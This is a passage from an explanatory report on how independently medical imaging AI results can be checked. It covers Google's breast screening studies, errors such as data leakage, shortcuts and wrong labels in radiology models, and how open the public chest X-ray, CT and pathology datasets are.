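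The reply also did not address the request for predictions and labels, which would have been the easiest to grant. A table giving the system's score for each woman and whether she developed cancer would have let anyone recompute the AUROC, or the sensitivity at a different threshold. It would not have shown whether any test patients were also in the training set, or whether the labels were right. The Google researchers did say that they were very cautious about sharing anything derived from patient data, de-identified or not, and they may have meant this to include predictions.

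The Google researchers argued against releasing the model freely. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and the researchers warned that people could misuse an unregulated copy. They noted that liability for medical AI was unresolved, so free access might put patients, doctors and developers at risk. They also said that medical technology has to remain "a sustainable venture". This last argument is commercial and may be fair, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the results.

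The safety argument has some force, because a finished cancer detector invites clinical use more than a general research model does. Still, Google released MedGemma's weights in 2025 under terms of use, after training it partly on private patient images, so the company evidently came to think that at least some medical models can be released with conditions. Google could also have kept the detector and let outside researchers send in their own images for testing.

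Finally, the Google researchers pointed to growing evidence that a model's weights can reveal properties of its training data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had raised the same concern and thought that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one patient can influence the model, could ease it. The Google researchers replied that such protections were still under active research. In 2020 neither side had evidence about this particular model, and the risk from releasing weights varies considerably between models. The concern does not apply to the training code.

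### A larger test in 2026

The next major evidence came in March 2026, when Kelly, Wilson and colleagues published *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They tested version 1.2 of the system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five services of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Of these women, 2,001 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

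The AI's sensitivity was 0.541, against 0.437 for the first human reader, and its specificity was 0.943 against 0.952. It flagged about 208 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more without it. The sensitivity figures look low because they include cancers found only when symptoms appeared or at the next screen three years later. The AI flagged about a quarter of each of these two groups. It did particularly well on women attending for the first time, recalling 7.1% of them for further tests, compared with 11.8% for the first reader.

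In 2020 the UK gain was clearest in specificity, but in the later study by Kelly and colleagues the gain was in sensitivity and specificity had slipped. Much of this change may come from the threshold, because Kelly and colleagues chose one that favoured catching cancers. With the 2020 scores for each woman, an outside researcher could have adjusted the threshold and compared the two versions more fairly.

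### The silent run

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 screening sites in two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. It read the mammograms of 9,266 women soon after they were taken, but its output did not affect anyone's care.

The team had set the AI's threshold using older images, mostly from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team then raised the threshold, and the AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both. The team had aimed to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader, but at the second service it was still more than five points above.

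The AUROC did not show any of this because it ignores the threshold. Measured per breast, it was 0.98 in both the old data and the live run. The scores had drifted upwards as a whole, so a fixed threshold flagged many more healthy women. Newer scanners were one likely cause. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a recent Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

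An outsider could have found this problem with only a working copy of the model and some recent mammograms. This partly supports Google's view that code was not the most important thing to release, but it also strengthens the critics' case for releasing the model.

### What happened when people could overrule the AI

Kelly and colleagues calculated that if the AI replaced the second human reader, screening would detect 17.7% to 20.2% more cancers, depending on the local rules. That calculation does not include arbitration, in which senior readers decide whether to recall a woman whom one or both readers have flagged.

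A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), followed cases through arbitration. It started with 50,000 women from two of the same services and excluded about 9% of them, mostly because the AI could not process their images. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, carried out 8,732 arbitrations.

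Before arbitration, one human and the AI together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screens, compared with 15.4% for two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, so most of the gain in earlier detection disappeared. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, which met the test for noninferiority. The cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI saved an estimated 40% of reading time at similar accuracy.

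The readers overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged as having cancer, but they had reasons to doubt it. In 36 of the 84 cases where the true location was known, the AI had marked the wrong spot. It had also flagged 3,124 healthy women for recall, and the readers correctly decided not to recall 2,307 of them.

McKinney and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that AI could reduce the second reader's workload by 88% with no loss of accuracy. The estimate came from a computer simulation of a different arrangement, in which the second reader stepped in only when the AI and the first reader disagreed. The simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made without seeing the AI's output, so it could not show how they would respond to that output. Sharing the code and data would have let others repeat the simulation, but their results would have had the same limitation.

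### How independent was the checking?

The 2026 studies are good evidence that version 1.2 reads British mammograms about as well as a human reader, and they are much larger than the original UK test. But they did not reproduce the 2020 work, because neither study repeated the 2020 training. Version 1.2 has a changed design, and Warren and colleagues report that Google trained it on images from 76,142 women, 63,918 of them in the UK. Its strong results make the 2020 claims more believable but don't confirm any of the 2020 figures.

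The tests at the five services are only partly external validation. At one service, some women's images had been used for training. The researchers replaced those women with others before testing, but the model had still been trained on images from the same hospital, with its patient population, scanners and practices. The other services appear to have supplied no training images, which makes them a better test, and the results held up at all five. At each service, though, the team had first used local mammograms to choose the model's threshold. This is realistic, since Google would do the same before clinical use, but a hospital that installed the model without such tuning should expect worse results.

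The team was not independent either. Kelly, who signed the 2020 reply, works at Google, as do many of the study's other researchers. Warren works at the Royal Surrey NHS trust, and public research money paid for the wider project, but her team also includes Google staff. Google was therefore involved in every test described here. This does not make the results suspect, and the finding that earlier detection disappeared at arbitration was unfavourable to the company.

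Outsiders can now check more than they could in 2020. They can apply for the images in both 2026 studies, and Warren and colleagues published tables comparing the two arms' decisions, from which a reader can recalculate the main percentages. The access terms in both papers cover images and clinical data but not the model, so repeating the tests would still require Google's cooperation. Because every woman in the new studies was British, they don't test the American results of 2020, which were the most impressive.

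## Which errors can outsiders find with the data, with the model alone, or not at all?

Critics of Google's breast screening study asked for its code, its predictions and supervised access to its data, each of which exposes different errors. Outsiders can find some errors only by examining the training data and others by running the finished model on new images, but a few are visible only to the developer.

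### The same patients in training and test

Data leakage means that information from the test cases reaches the model in training and inflates its score. In the original split of VQA-RAD, a public set of questions about radiology images, some images appear in both the training and the test questions. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* notes this overlap and uses a different split to test MedGemma for that reason. A model that learned in training that a particular scan shows a bleed can answer a test question about the same scan from memory. Anyone can find the overlap by downloading the images and comparing them.

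Overlap between the training and test sets is harder to see when the images differ but the patient is the same. Suppose a hospital has five X-rays of every patient, and developers randomly put 80% of the images in the training set and 20% in the test set. A test image's patient is absent from the training set only if the patient's other four X-rays also landed in the test set, which has a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴). Almost every test patient is therefore also in the training set. With only two X-rays per patient, 80% of test images would still come from patients in the training set.

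Having the same patients in the training and test sets can greatly inflate reported accuracy. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test X-rays come from patients who are also in the training set, and the model is right on 70% of new patients. For the familiar patients, it uses features such as rib shape or a pacemaker to repeat the diagnosis it learned, which is right 95% of the time because many conditions last for years. It gets 380 of the 400 familiar cases and 420 of the 600 new ones right, so its reported accuracy is 80%. At a hospital with only new patients, its accuracy would be 70%.

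Overlap can also rank the wrong model first. A second model that memorizes less might be right on 74% of new patients and 78% of familiar ones. It would score 75.6% on the same test, below the first model, despite being more accurate on new patients. An outsider can detect the overlap with only a list of patient identifiers for each set, as long as each patient has the same code across sets.

The problem is subtler in pathology, because developers usually train the image encoder without diagnoses and add a classifier later. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by a team in Berlin, describes encoders trained on 200,000 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and the Charité hospital. The team also built a benchmark, TCGA-MS, from 128 TCGA slides covering 16 tumour subtypes. If any of those slides were also used in training, the encoders had already adapted to their tissue and staining before the test.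 Because the encoders never saw the diagnoses, this should inflate scores less than in the example above. It would also help all the team's own encoders about equally, so it would matter little for the team's main question of how to mix magnifications in training. It would matter more in a comparison with an encoder trained on other slides. Outsiders could check for overlap if they had a list of the TCGA slides used in training, and they would not need the Charité slides.

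The classifier's data also needs to be split carefully. TCGA-MS takes 525 small patches from each slide. If the patches were split at random for five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, the training set would contain about 420 patches from the same slide as any given test patch.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. For example, two hospitals might each supply half of the X-rays, with pneumonia in 60% of patients at the first and 10% at the second. A model that only recognises the hospital, perhaps from the scanner's grey tones or a marker on the film, can predict "pneumonia" for every patient at the first and "healthy" for every patient at the second. It would be right 75% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.77, on a test set drawn from the same two hospitals,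 but no better than chance at a third.

Someone with the training data and the hospital labels can spot the risk by counting the disease rate at each hospital. Someone with only the weights can check whether the model encodes the hospital by training a small classifier to predict it from the encoder's output. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, ran such a probe on OpenI, a public set of chest X-rays and reports, and could recover the source of an image. But OpenI has no hospital labels, so they used folder names and similar metadata as stand-ins and do not call the result hospital recognition. The probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it. The alteration to the model that removed the most source information also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most, so some of that information may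 be useful for diagnosis.

Models may also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. In ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), some images labelled as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show patients already being treated with a chest drain. A model trained on these images may learn to find the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked two VLMs whether a drain was visible in 150 of the images labelled as pneumothorax, and both answered yes for more than half. These counts are rough because they come from the models, but a radiologist could check them by looking at the images.

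### Wrong labels

Most reference answers in this field come from a radiologist's report, which can be wrong or incomplete. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), board-certified radiologists compared reports with the X-rays themselves and passed those in which every clinically important finding was correct. They rejected 30 of the 97 original reports (31%), which researchers would normally treat as the correct answers, and about 61% of the 970 reports that a model had written for the same X-rays.

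This distorts the automatic scores that treat the original report as correct. One common program, CheXbert, turns each report into a list of findings and compares the lists. Its scores did not correlate positively with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13, which could be chance). RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore correlated more strongly, at 0.37 and 0.40. GREEN, which is designed to penalise clinically significant errors and ignore trivial ones, had the highest correlation, at 0.70.

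The 31% rejection rate may not hold elsewhere, because the X-rays came from one public dataset and the radiologists had time to annotate only 97 of the 293 eligible cases. Still, finding this kind of error requires access to both the image and its report, and radiologists' time to compare them.

### Better method or more data?

Google changed MedGemma's training data, training method and prompts together for version 1.5, and its researchers note that changing the prompts alone sometimes had a significant effect on scores. Separating the causes cleanly means training four models, one for each combination of old or new data and old or new method, and testing them all with the same prompts. This requires both datasets and the training code.

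Even with public data, it is easy to confuse the effect of the training images with that of the training method. Bouaziz and colleagues compared two starting points for the same small image encoder, training both versions on the NIH images and testing them on Stanford's CheXpert images. The version that started from self-supervised training on chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.82 for the one that started from labelled everyday photographs. When the researchers also retrained part of the encoder, the gap narrowed to 0.88 against 0.85. The architecture and diagnostic labels were identical, so the starting point would explain the gap. But the starting points differed in both training method and images, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The team had also lost the records of individual runs and could not say whether the gap was larger than the ordinary variation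 between runs.

### What running the model reveals

Some serious failures need no training data to find. The tester needs a working copy of the model and labelled images from anywhere.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the X-ray when they answer a question about it. The researchers put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems with open weights: five VLMs, two language models that received only the question, as a control, and a simple classifier built on an image encoder that received only the X-ray. They kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray with the same or the opposite correct answer, blacked out the area a radiologist had marked, or replaced the X-ray with noise or a photograph of a cat.

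The results for the five VLMs varied widely:

- LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image.
- Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, and 13.6% when it did not. Its answers moved, but not with the disease.
- Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed between 48% and 54% of their correct answers when the right answer reversed. A perfect reader would have changed all of them. They also changed between 22% and 26% when the right answer stayed the same, so only the difference, 23 to 31 percentage points, reflects the disease.

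Ordinary accuracy hid much of this. The text-only version of MedGemma-27B, which received no X-rays, scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the 452 questions about findings that were all present, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%, it scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma-4-26B.

The fairer comparison uses only the 1,976 questions that require the image, scored by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4%, and the text-only model 53.0%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

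The labels taken from reports contain errors, so some of the answers that stayed the same after a swap may have been right. But the pattern is too strong for label errors to explain most of it, and each system fell into the same category as before when the team repeated the swaps on 1,380 CheXpert questions. The repeat is also useful because Google trained MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, the source of the main test, but lists CheXpert as data the original model had not seen.

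An average score can also hide a model's failure to detect one disease. Kale and Bajwa asked five open VLMs 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each of seven findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs). On the same images, MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu 67%. The two models that detected none did not express uncertainty. HuatuoGPT-Vision wrote that the lungs were well expanded, and Qwen2.5-VL described the sign of a collapsed lung and then denied that it was there.

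Kale and Bajwa then tested other prompts and full-resolution images, but neither helped Qwen2.5-VL, and a version with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of the 432. The two models also missed all 432 pneumothoraces in a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, where radiologists had outlined each one. Access to the weights allowed a further test, in which a simple classifier could identify pneumothorax cases from the failing models' internal states. Some of the information was therefore present in the models but not reflected in their answers. An outsider with only a chat window could have found the failure but not this partial explanation.

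Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical adaptations of Qwen2.5-VL, so the gap between 67% and zero must come from how their developers adapted it. Comparing the weights cannot show whether the medical data or the training method made the difference.

A model can also fail when the hospital changes. Bouaziz and colleagues trained VLMs to match X-rays with reports on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested them on OpenI, from the US. For each image, the model had to find the matching report among 6,800 entries. The right report was in its top ten 0.20% to 0.22% of the time, compared with 0.15% for guessing. This is weak evidence of a hospital effect, because the models were also poor on PadChest, where the rate was about 0.25%, compared with 0.07% for guessing. The scoring was also strict, since a report with the same content for another patient counted as a miss. The jump in recalls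 during the London silent run of Google's breast screening system is better evidence.

### Scores on private test sets

Outsiders can download MedGemma 1.5 but not several of the test sets used for its headline results. For those scores, they have to rely on Google's documents, which are inconsistent.

The abstract of Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives the model's gain over the first MedGemma on MRI scans as 11% in absolute terms, but the report's results table shows accuracy rising from 51.3% to 64.7%, which is 13.4 points. Google's announcement of the model, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026), gives the gain as 14%, from 51% to 65%. The announcement matches the table apart from rounding, so the abstract is probably wrong.

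The pathology result has a different problem. The abstract reports a 47% gain in macro F1, the average F1 across categories of answer. The matching row of the table does rise by 47 points, from 2.2 to 49.4, but its label is ROUGE-L, and Golden and Mahvar call it ROUGE-L too. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording of two texts matches in the same order. The model had become much better at writing text that resembles a pathologist's, but a reader of the abstract would think it had become much better at sorting slides into diagnoses. Google says earlier work found that ROUGE-L correlated well with pathologists' judgment. But it also rewarded the model for ROUGE-L during reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may be a matter of style.

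Anyone who reads the documents can see these contradictions, but the more important errors would not be visible there. Google built the MRI test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 50%, and the first MedGemma scored barely higher. Google extracted the labels from reports using text patterns and a Gemini model, and a radiologist reviewed a random sample. If a report did not mention a condition, Google counted it as absent. The label error rate could be low or high, and outsiders cannot measure it.

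The questions also included the patient's history from the original report. A patient whose history mentions multiple sclerosis is more likely to show signs of it on the scan, so a model could score above 50% without using the image. Repeating the test with no scans, or with other patients' scans, would show how much the image contributes. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with public X-rays, but only Google and its partners can do it with these scans.

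Accuracy on CT rose from 58.2% to 61.1% on 1,229 examples, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. If the two models' errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. The errors are probably related, which would narrow the margin, but checking this requires each model's answer on each case.

Outsiders can get closer to an answer with public scans. Google also tested both versions on CT-RATE, a public chest CT dataset it had not used in training, and macro F1 rose from 23.5 to 26.9. Anyone can rerun that test, which did not include patient histories. It supports a modest improvement on CT but did not cover MRI. An outsider could compare the two models on other MRI scans to see whether the new version is better there, but that would not show whether 64.7% is correct.

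### Why open test data is not enough

Google reports two average F1 scores for the first MedGemma on detecting five conditions in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and explains the difference. The score of 88.9 comes from 1,532 cases with labels that radiologists reviewed, and it leaves out any condition that the radiology report does not mention or describes as uncertain. The score of 40.5 comes from 2,461 cases with the dataset's original labels, and it counts unmentioned and uncertain conditions as absent.

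The treatment of missing labels could produce most of this gap by itself. Suppose 300 X-rays have reports, of which 20 say fluid is present, 10 say it is absent and 270 do not mention it. A model flags 18 of the 20, 2 of the 10 and 50 of the 270. If the unmentioned cases are excluded, the model has 18 correct flags, 2 false alarms and 2 misses, and its F1 is 0.90. Counting those cases as fluid-free adds 50 false alarms and lowers the F1 to 0.40. In both calculations, the model flags about a fifth of the patients counted as fluid-free. The real tests also differ in their cases and in the source of their labels, so the example does not show how much each difference contributes.

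The choice of version can also change which model scores higher. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the first version (88.4 to 85.0) but lower on the second (37.8 to 39.4). "F1 on MIMIC-CXR" therefore doesn't fully describe a test, even though researchers can get the images.

A released benchmark can also differ from the experiment that its author describes. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, an independent researcher in Kraków, audited a pilot study of the author's own in July 2026. The pilot was supposed to compare two prompts across five families of VLMs on 30 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, which meant 300 generated reports. The audit uncovered a long list of departures from that plan:

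- Both prompts for Claude, Anthropic's model, were in fact the same third prompt. The program had loaded a default before the line that was meant to replace it, so 60 of the 300 reports could not show any difference between the prompts.
- Four X-rays reached the models with black and white reversed, because the code ignored a setting in the image files.
- The 30 studies came from 28 patients, and the selection code allowed validation cases as well as test cases.
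- Three reports were missing, and the log recorded two of the missing ones as successes.
- The statistical code dropped missing results separately for each model and then cut the lists to equal length. After the first gap, it was comparing different cases.

Correcting the statistics changed little. Before adjustment for multiple tests, 27 of 45 pairwise comparisons looked significant, up from 26. Recalculation could not supply the comparison between prompts, which had never been run, and Kozłowski withdrew the study's claims about model performance and prompts. After corrections to the manuscript, the public archive still contained the old results and the wrong model names. It also lacked the code that connected to each model provider, so readers could not tell which names were right.

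The pilot was small and nobody else has repeated the audit, so we can't tell how common such errors are. But they are ordinary programming mistakes, and credentialed access to MIMIC-CXR would not have exposed the wrong prompt. Kozłowski needed the code that made the calls, and even then had to infer what the program sent because the pilot kept no record of the requests.

The table lists the least access that would let an outsider detect each error.

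| Error | What an outsider needs to detect it | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients or slides in training and test | A list of patients or slides in each set | How much the overlap raised the score, without a new test |
| Dependence on hospital or treatment | Training data with hospital labels, or the model and images from new hospitals | From the model alone, which feature it learned and why |
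| Wrong reference labels | The test images and reports, and radiologists to read them | How training on similar errors affected the model |
| Gain credited to the method when it came from more data | Both training sets and the training code | Nothing, if the outsider can afford to retrain |
| Answers that ignore the image | A working copy of the model and labelled images | Why it happens |
| One disease missed entirely | A working copy of the model and enough positive cases of that disease | Whether the training data or the method caused it |
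| Poor performance at a new hospital | A working copy of the model and local labelled images | The cause |
| Wrong score on a private test set | Not detectable, apart from contradictions between documents | The true score, label errors and use of the image |
| Score that depends on how the test treats missing labels | The test's label rules and case list | Nothing, if the model is also available |
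| Experiment that differs from its description | The code as run, the exact prompts and images, and the raw outputs | Anything the researchers did not record |

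## Which open datasets exist, and how open are they?

Outside researchers can get nearly 700,000 chest X-ray studies with the radiologist's report, fewer than 60,000 chest CT scans with reports, and tens of millions of figures from medical articles. Much of this data is available only under certain conditions. PhysioNet, a data repository run by a team at MIT, vets each applicant for the chest X-ray dataset MIMIC-CXR. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, distributes ReXGradient-160K, another chest X-ray dataset, only to users who sign a licence.

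| Dataset | Size | Origin | Text | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 X-rays, 227,835 studies | One Boston hospital | Reports in English | Credentialed, through PhysioNet |
| CheXpert Plus | About 223,000 X-rays, 187,711 studies | Stanford's hospital | Reports in English | Registration; non-commercial research |
| PadChest | Over 160,000 X-rays, 67,000 patients | One hospital in Alicante, Spain | Reports in Spanish | Registration; research agreement |
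| IU X-ray (also called OpenI) | 7,470 X-rays | Indiana, US | Reports in English | Free download |
| ReXGradient-160K | 273,004 X-rays, 160,000 studies (140,000 for training) | 79 US sites | Reports in English | Signed licence on Hugging Face |
| CT-RATE | 25,692 chest CT scans, 21,304 patients | One Istanbul hospital | Radiology reports | Hugging Face; non-commercial licence |
| PMC-OA (2023) | About 1.6 million pairs | Journal articles | Captions | Free download |
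| BIOMEDICA (2025) | About 24 million pairs | Journal articles | Captions and passages that cite the figure | Free download; licences vary by article |
| Open-PMC-18M (2025) | About 18 million pairs | Journal articles | Captions | Free download |
| TCGA | Tumour slides from about 11,000 patients | US cancer genetics programme | Scanned pathology reports | Free download |
| GTEx | About 25,000 slides of non-diseased tissue | Deceased US donors | Short pathologist's notes | Free download |
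| Quilt-1M | About 1 million pairs | Mostly teaching videos on YouTube | Transcribed narration, captions | On request, for research |

### Hospital scans and reports

For five years MIMIC-CXR was the only large set of X-rays with English reports. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) added a second by publishing the reports for Stanford's CheXpert images, after replacing almost a million names, dates and other identifying details. It also includes each patient's age, sex, race, insurance type and body mass index, which lets outsiders check whether a model does worse for some groups.

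*ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) then added studies from 79 sites in three US health systems. Gradient Health, a company that works on access to health data for commercial research, supplied the records, and two of its founders are among the researchers. The data use agreement required the team to shrink every image to 25% of its original dimensions. If that applies to each side, an X-ray of 2,500 by 3,000 pixels becomes 625 by 750. Many VLMs shrink X-rays to about that size anyway, but researchers can't use this set to test whether sharper images help with faint signs such as the thin line of a small pneumothorax.

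The patient counts for ReXGradient's training, validation and public test sets add up exactly to the total of 109,487, so no patient appears in more than one of them. *ReXVQA* (2025), which describes a set of questions built on the same data, reports 109,722 patients for the public data and the private test set together, only 235 more than the public total. But *ReXrank* (2024) reports 7,004 patients for the private test set alone. Either one of these counts is wrong or most of the private test patients also appear in the public data.

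These sets are enough to train a strong model. Liu and colleagues trained UniRG-CXR on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, ReXGradient and IU X-ray, so an outsider can get all of its medical training data. The data come from "over 80 institutions" but are less varied than that suggests, because 79 of them must be ReXGradient's sites. Going by the full size of each release, about three quarters of the studies come from Boston and Stanford.

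Reports on three-dimensional scans are scarcer. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) lists three chest CT sets with reports: CT-RATE, INSPECT (about 23,000 scans, with only the impression section of each report) and BIMCV-R (about 8,000). A US lung cancer screening trial, NLST, supplies another 72,000 scans, but without reports. Duke University's RadChestCT has 36,316 scans, which would make it the largest of the sets with reports, but Duke had released only 10% of them when *RadAgent* (2026) used it for testing.

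### Figures, captions and slides

The literature sets all draw on PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical articles. The searches for the 2025 sets covered more articles than the search for PMC-OA, and Open-PMC-18M also splits figures with several panels into separate images. The totals are a poor guide to how much clinical material the sets contain. BIOMEDICA, for example, includes charts and diagrams, which a filter as strict as Google's for MedGemma would remove.

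TCGA and GTEx were genetics projects, and their slides are almost a by-product. The slides are excellent for training an image encoder without text but less useful for training a VLM, because a TCGA report describes a whole tumour and a GTEx note may be only a few words long. Quilt-1M fills some of this gap with pathologists' spoken explanations of slides as they move around them, although the speech and the image are not always aligned.

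### What "public" covers

Papers describe nearly all of these datasets as public, but the conditions for access differ. Anyone can download IU X-ray or GTEx. For CheXpert Plus or ReXGradient, users must first give their name and accept terms, and for MIMIC-CXR, applicants need approval. Datasets at any of these levels of access may also prohibit commercial use.

Terms like these also limit what later studies can share. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a study of X-ray classification, describes ReXGradient as publicly available, but the study's researchers may not pass on the images or reports, and can share summary tables only as far as the dataset agreement permits. A reader who wants to check the study has to sign the same licence to get the data and write to the researchers for their code.

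PhysioNet holds over 400 datasets, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*, and most need no login. The PhysioNet team expects its oversight to tighten, though, and accepts that the data may become less open to protect privacy and security.

### Applying for MIMIC-CXR

A doctoral student who wants MIMIC-CXR would go through these steps:

1. Create a PhysioNet account and submit a credentialing application with personal details and a description of the research. MIT requires students and postdocs to name a supervisor as a reference, and PhysioNet emails that person for confirmation.
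2. Take a course in research ethics and data privacy, "Data or Specimens Only Research", from the training provider CITI. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* tell everyone to register as an MIT affiliate, whatever their university, which makes the course free. The student must upload the full training report, because PhysioNet does not accept the certificate.
3. Wait for approval. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* gives one to two weeks as typical. In June 2026, however, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of "significant delays" after staffing changes, without saying how long the queue was.
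4. Open the dataset's page and sign the data use agreement.
5. Download the files, or work on them in the cloud. Amazon's copy is free, while Google charges the user for downloads.

Each member of a research group has to do all of this separately, so a supervisor cannot give the files to a student, and a lecturer cannot share them with a class.

None of the steps for getting access is difficult for someone at a university, and the data is free. The steps are harder for people without an institution, such as independent auditors or patient groups, who need a reference and a research purpose that PhysioNet will accept.

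The agreement has ten short terms. Users promise not to identify any person or institution in the data, not to share access, and to keep the files secure. They must tell PhysioNet if they find details that might identify someone, and they may access the data only for "lawful use in scientific research". Anyone who openly publishes results must also put the code in an open repository. This rule is stricter than the policies of four of the five radiology journals that Lee and colleagues surveyed. If researchers followed it consistently, most MIMIC-CXR papers would come with code.

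None of the ten terms in PhysioNet's agreement mentions trained models. Google used MIMIC-CXR to train MedGemma and then released the weights for others to build on. The agreement leaves it unclear how much of what they do with the weights counts as "scientific research".

### Commercial AI services

The ban on sharing access also covers AI companies. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told researchers not to send records through OpenAI's API or paste them into ChatGPT, and suggested Microsoft's Azure service with human review turned off. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) doesn't recommend any service by name, but strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. Anyone who uses a cloud service must check that the company does not store the data, train on it or let employees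 read it. PhysioNet adds that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because of logging and caching, and that researchers should avoid any service whose practices they cannot verify.

This makes some models much easier to test on MIMIC-CXR than others. A university group can run MedGemma or Qwen3-VL on it without asking anyone. To test GPT-5 or Gemini, the group needs an account with the right settings and has to trust the company that those settings work. Liu and colleagues compared UniRG-CXR with GPT-5 on MIMIC-CXR and found that GPT-5, when given the patient's previous report, did only slightly better than copying that report. They work at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, so they probably found the comparison easier to arrange than most groups would.

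A group without such an account could test commercial models on IU X-ray, which doesn't have these rules. But anyone can download it, including the companies that train the models, and a dataset this old could well be in their training data, so a good score on it would be hard to interpret.

Researchers also cannot print a MIMIC-CXR image or report in a paper without the patient's explicit consent. Because the patients are anonymous, researchers cannot get that consent, so a paper cannot show readers, for example, a case on which two models disagreed. PhysioNet suggests making up an example or reusing one from the original MIMIC papers.

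### Few hospitals, different habits

Most of the X-rays come from the United States, and they cover a narrower group of patients than their number suggests. For MIMIC-CXR, the Boston team started with patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then added those patients' other chest X-rays from the same years (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-CXR Database*, 2024). The dataset therefore excludes people who had only routine outpatient X-rays.

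Report style also varies between datasets. In CheXpert Plus, 47,328 of the 187,711 reports (25%) have a findings section, where the radiologist describes the image in detail. Every ReXGradient report has one, because the team dropped reports without it. Findings sections average 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) in CheXpert Plus and about 32 in ReXGradient, while impressions average 71 and about 11. The teams may have counted tokens differently, and GPT-4o sorted the ReXGradient reports into sections, which may have shortened some. Neither seems likely to explain the sixfold gap in impression length. A model that learned to write long impressions from CheXpert Plus would lose points on ReXGradient even if it read every X-ray correctly.

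### Labels taken from reports

Most of the disease labels in these datasets come from software. Trained physicians labelled 27% of the PadChest reports, and a neural network labelled the rest (Bustos, 2019). For CheXpert Plus, programs such as CheXbert extracted all the labels for 14 conditions.

Chambon and colleagues tested those labels against radiologists' labels. Eight radiologists labelled one sample from the report text, and two labelled another sample from the X-rays alone. CheXbert's labels from the impression section had an F1 of 0.93 against the text labels, so CheXbert extracts labels from reports accurately. Against the X-ray labels, the same method scored 0.34, and the best alternative scored 0.44. Chambon and colleagues concluded that such labels might not be reliable for training image classifiers.

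The test may exaggerate the problem. The image sample had only 154 cases for 14 conditions, and a radiologist who sees an X-ray without the patient's history will sometimes reach a different answer from one who knows it. But the gap is very large and fits the high rejection rate for original reports in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues.

How researchers treat uncertain labels can also change the training set. In CheXpert Plus, 6,042 images are labeled positive for pneumonia and 18,771 are labeled uncertain. Chambon and colleagues counted uncertain labels as positive in their test, which would give 24,813 cases of pneumonia. Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025), in *RadVLM Instruction Dataset*, counted uncertain labels as absent when they prepared training data for their chest X-ray model. On the CheXpert Plus labels, that rule would leave 6,042 cases, about a quarter as many.

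### Captions written for readers of articles

A radiology report is supposed to cover the whole image, including what is normal. A journal caption usually describes only what the article is about, for example "CT at six months, showing the lesion (arrow)", and may depend on text elsewhere in the article. Journals also favour unusual cases, so caption datasets contain a higher proportion of rare tumours and a lower proportion of normal scans than a hospital's own images.

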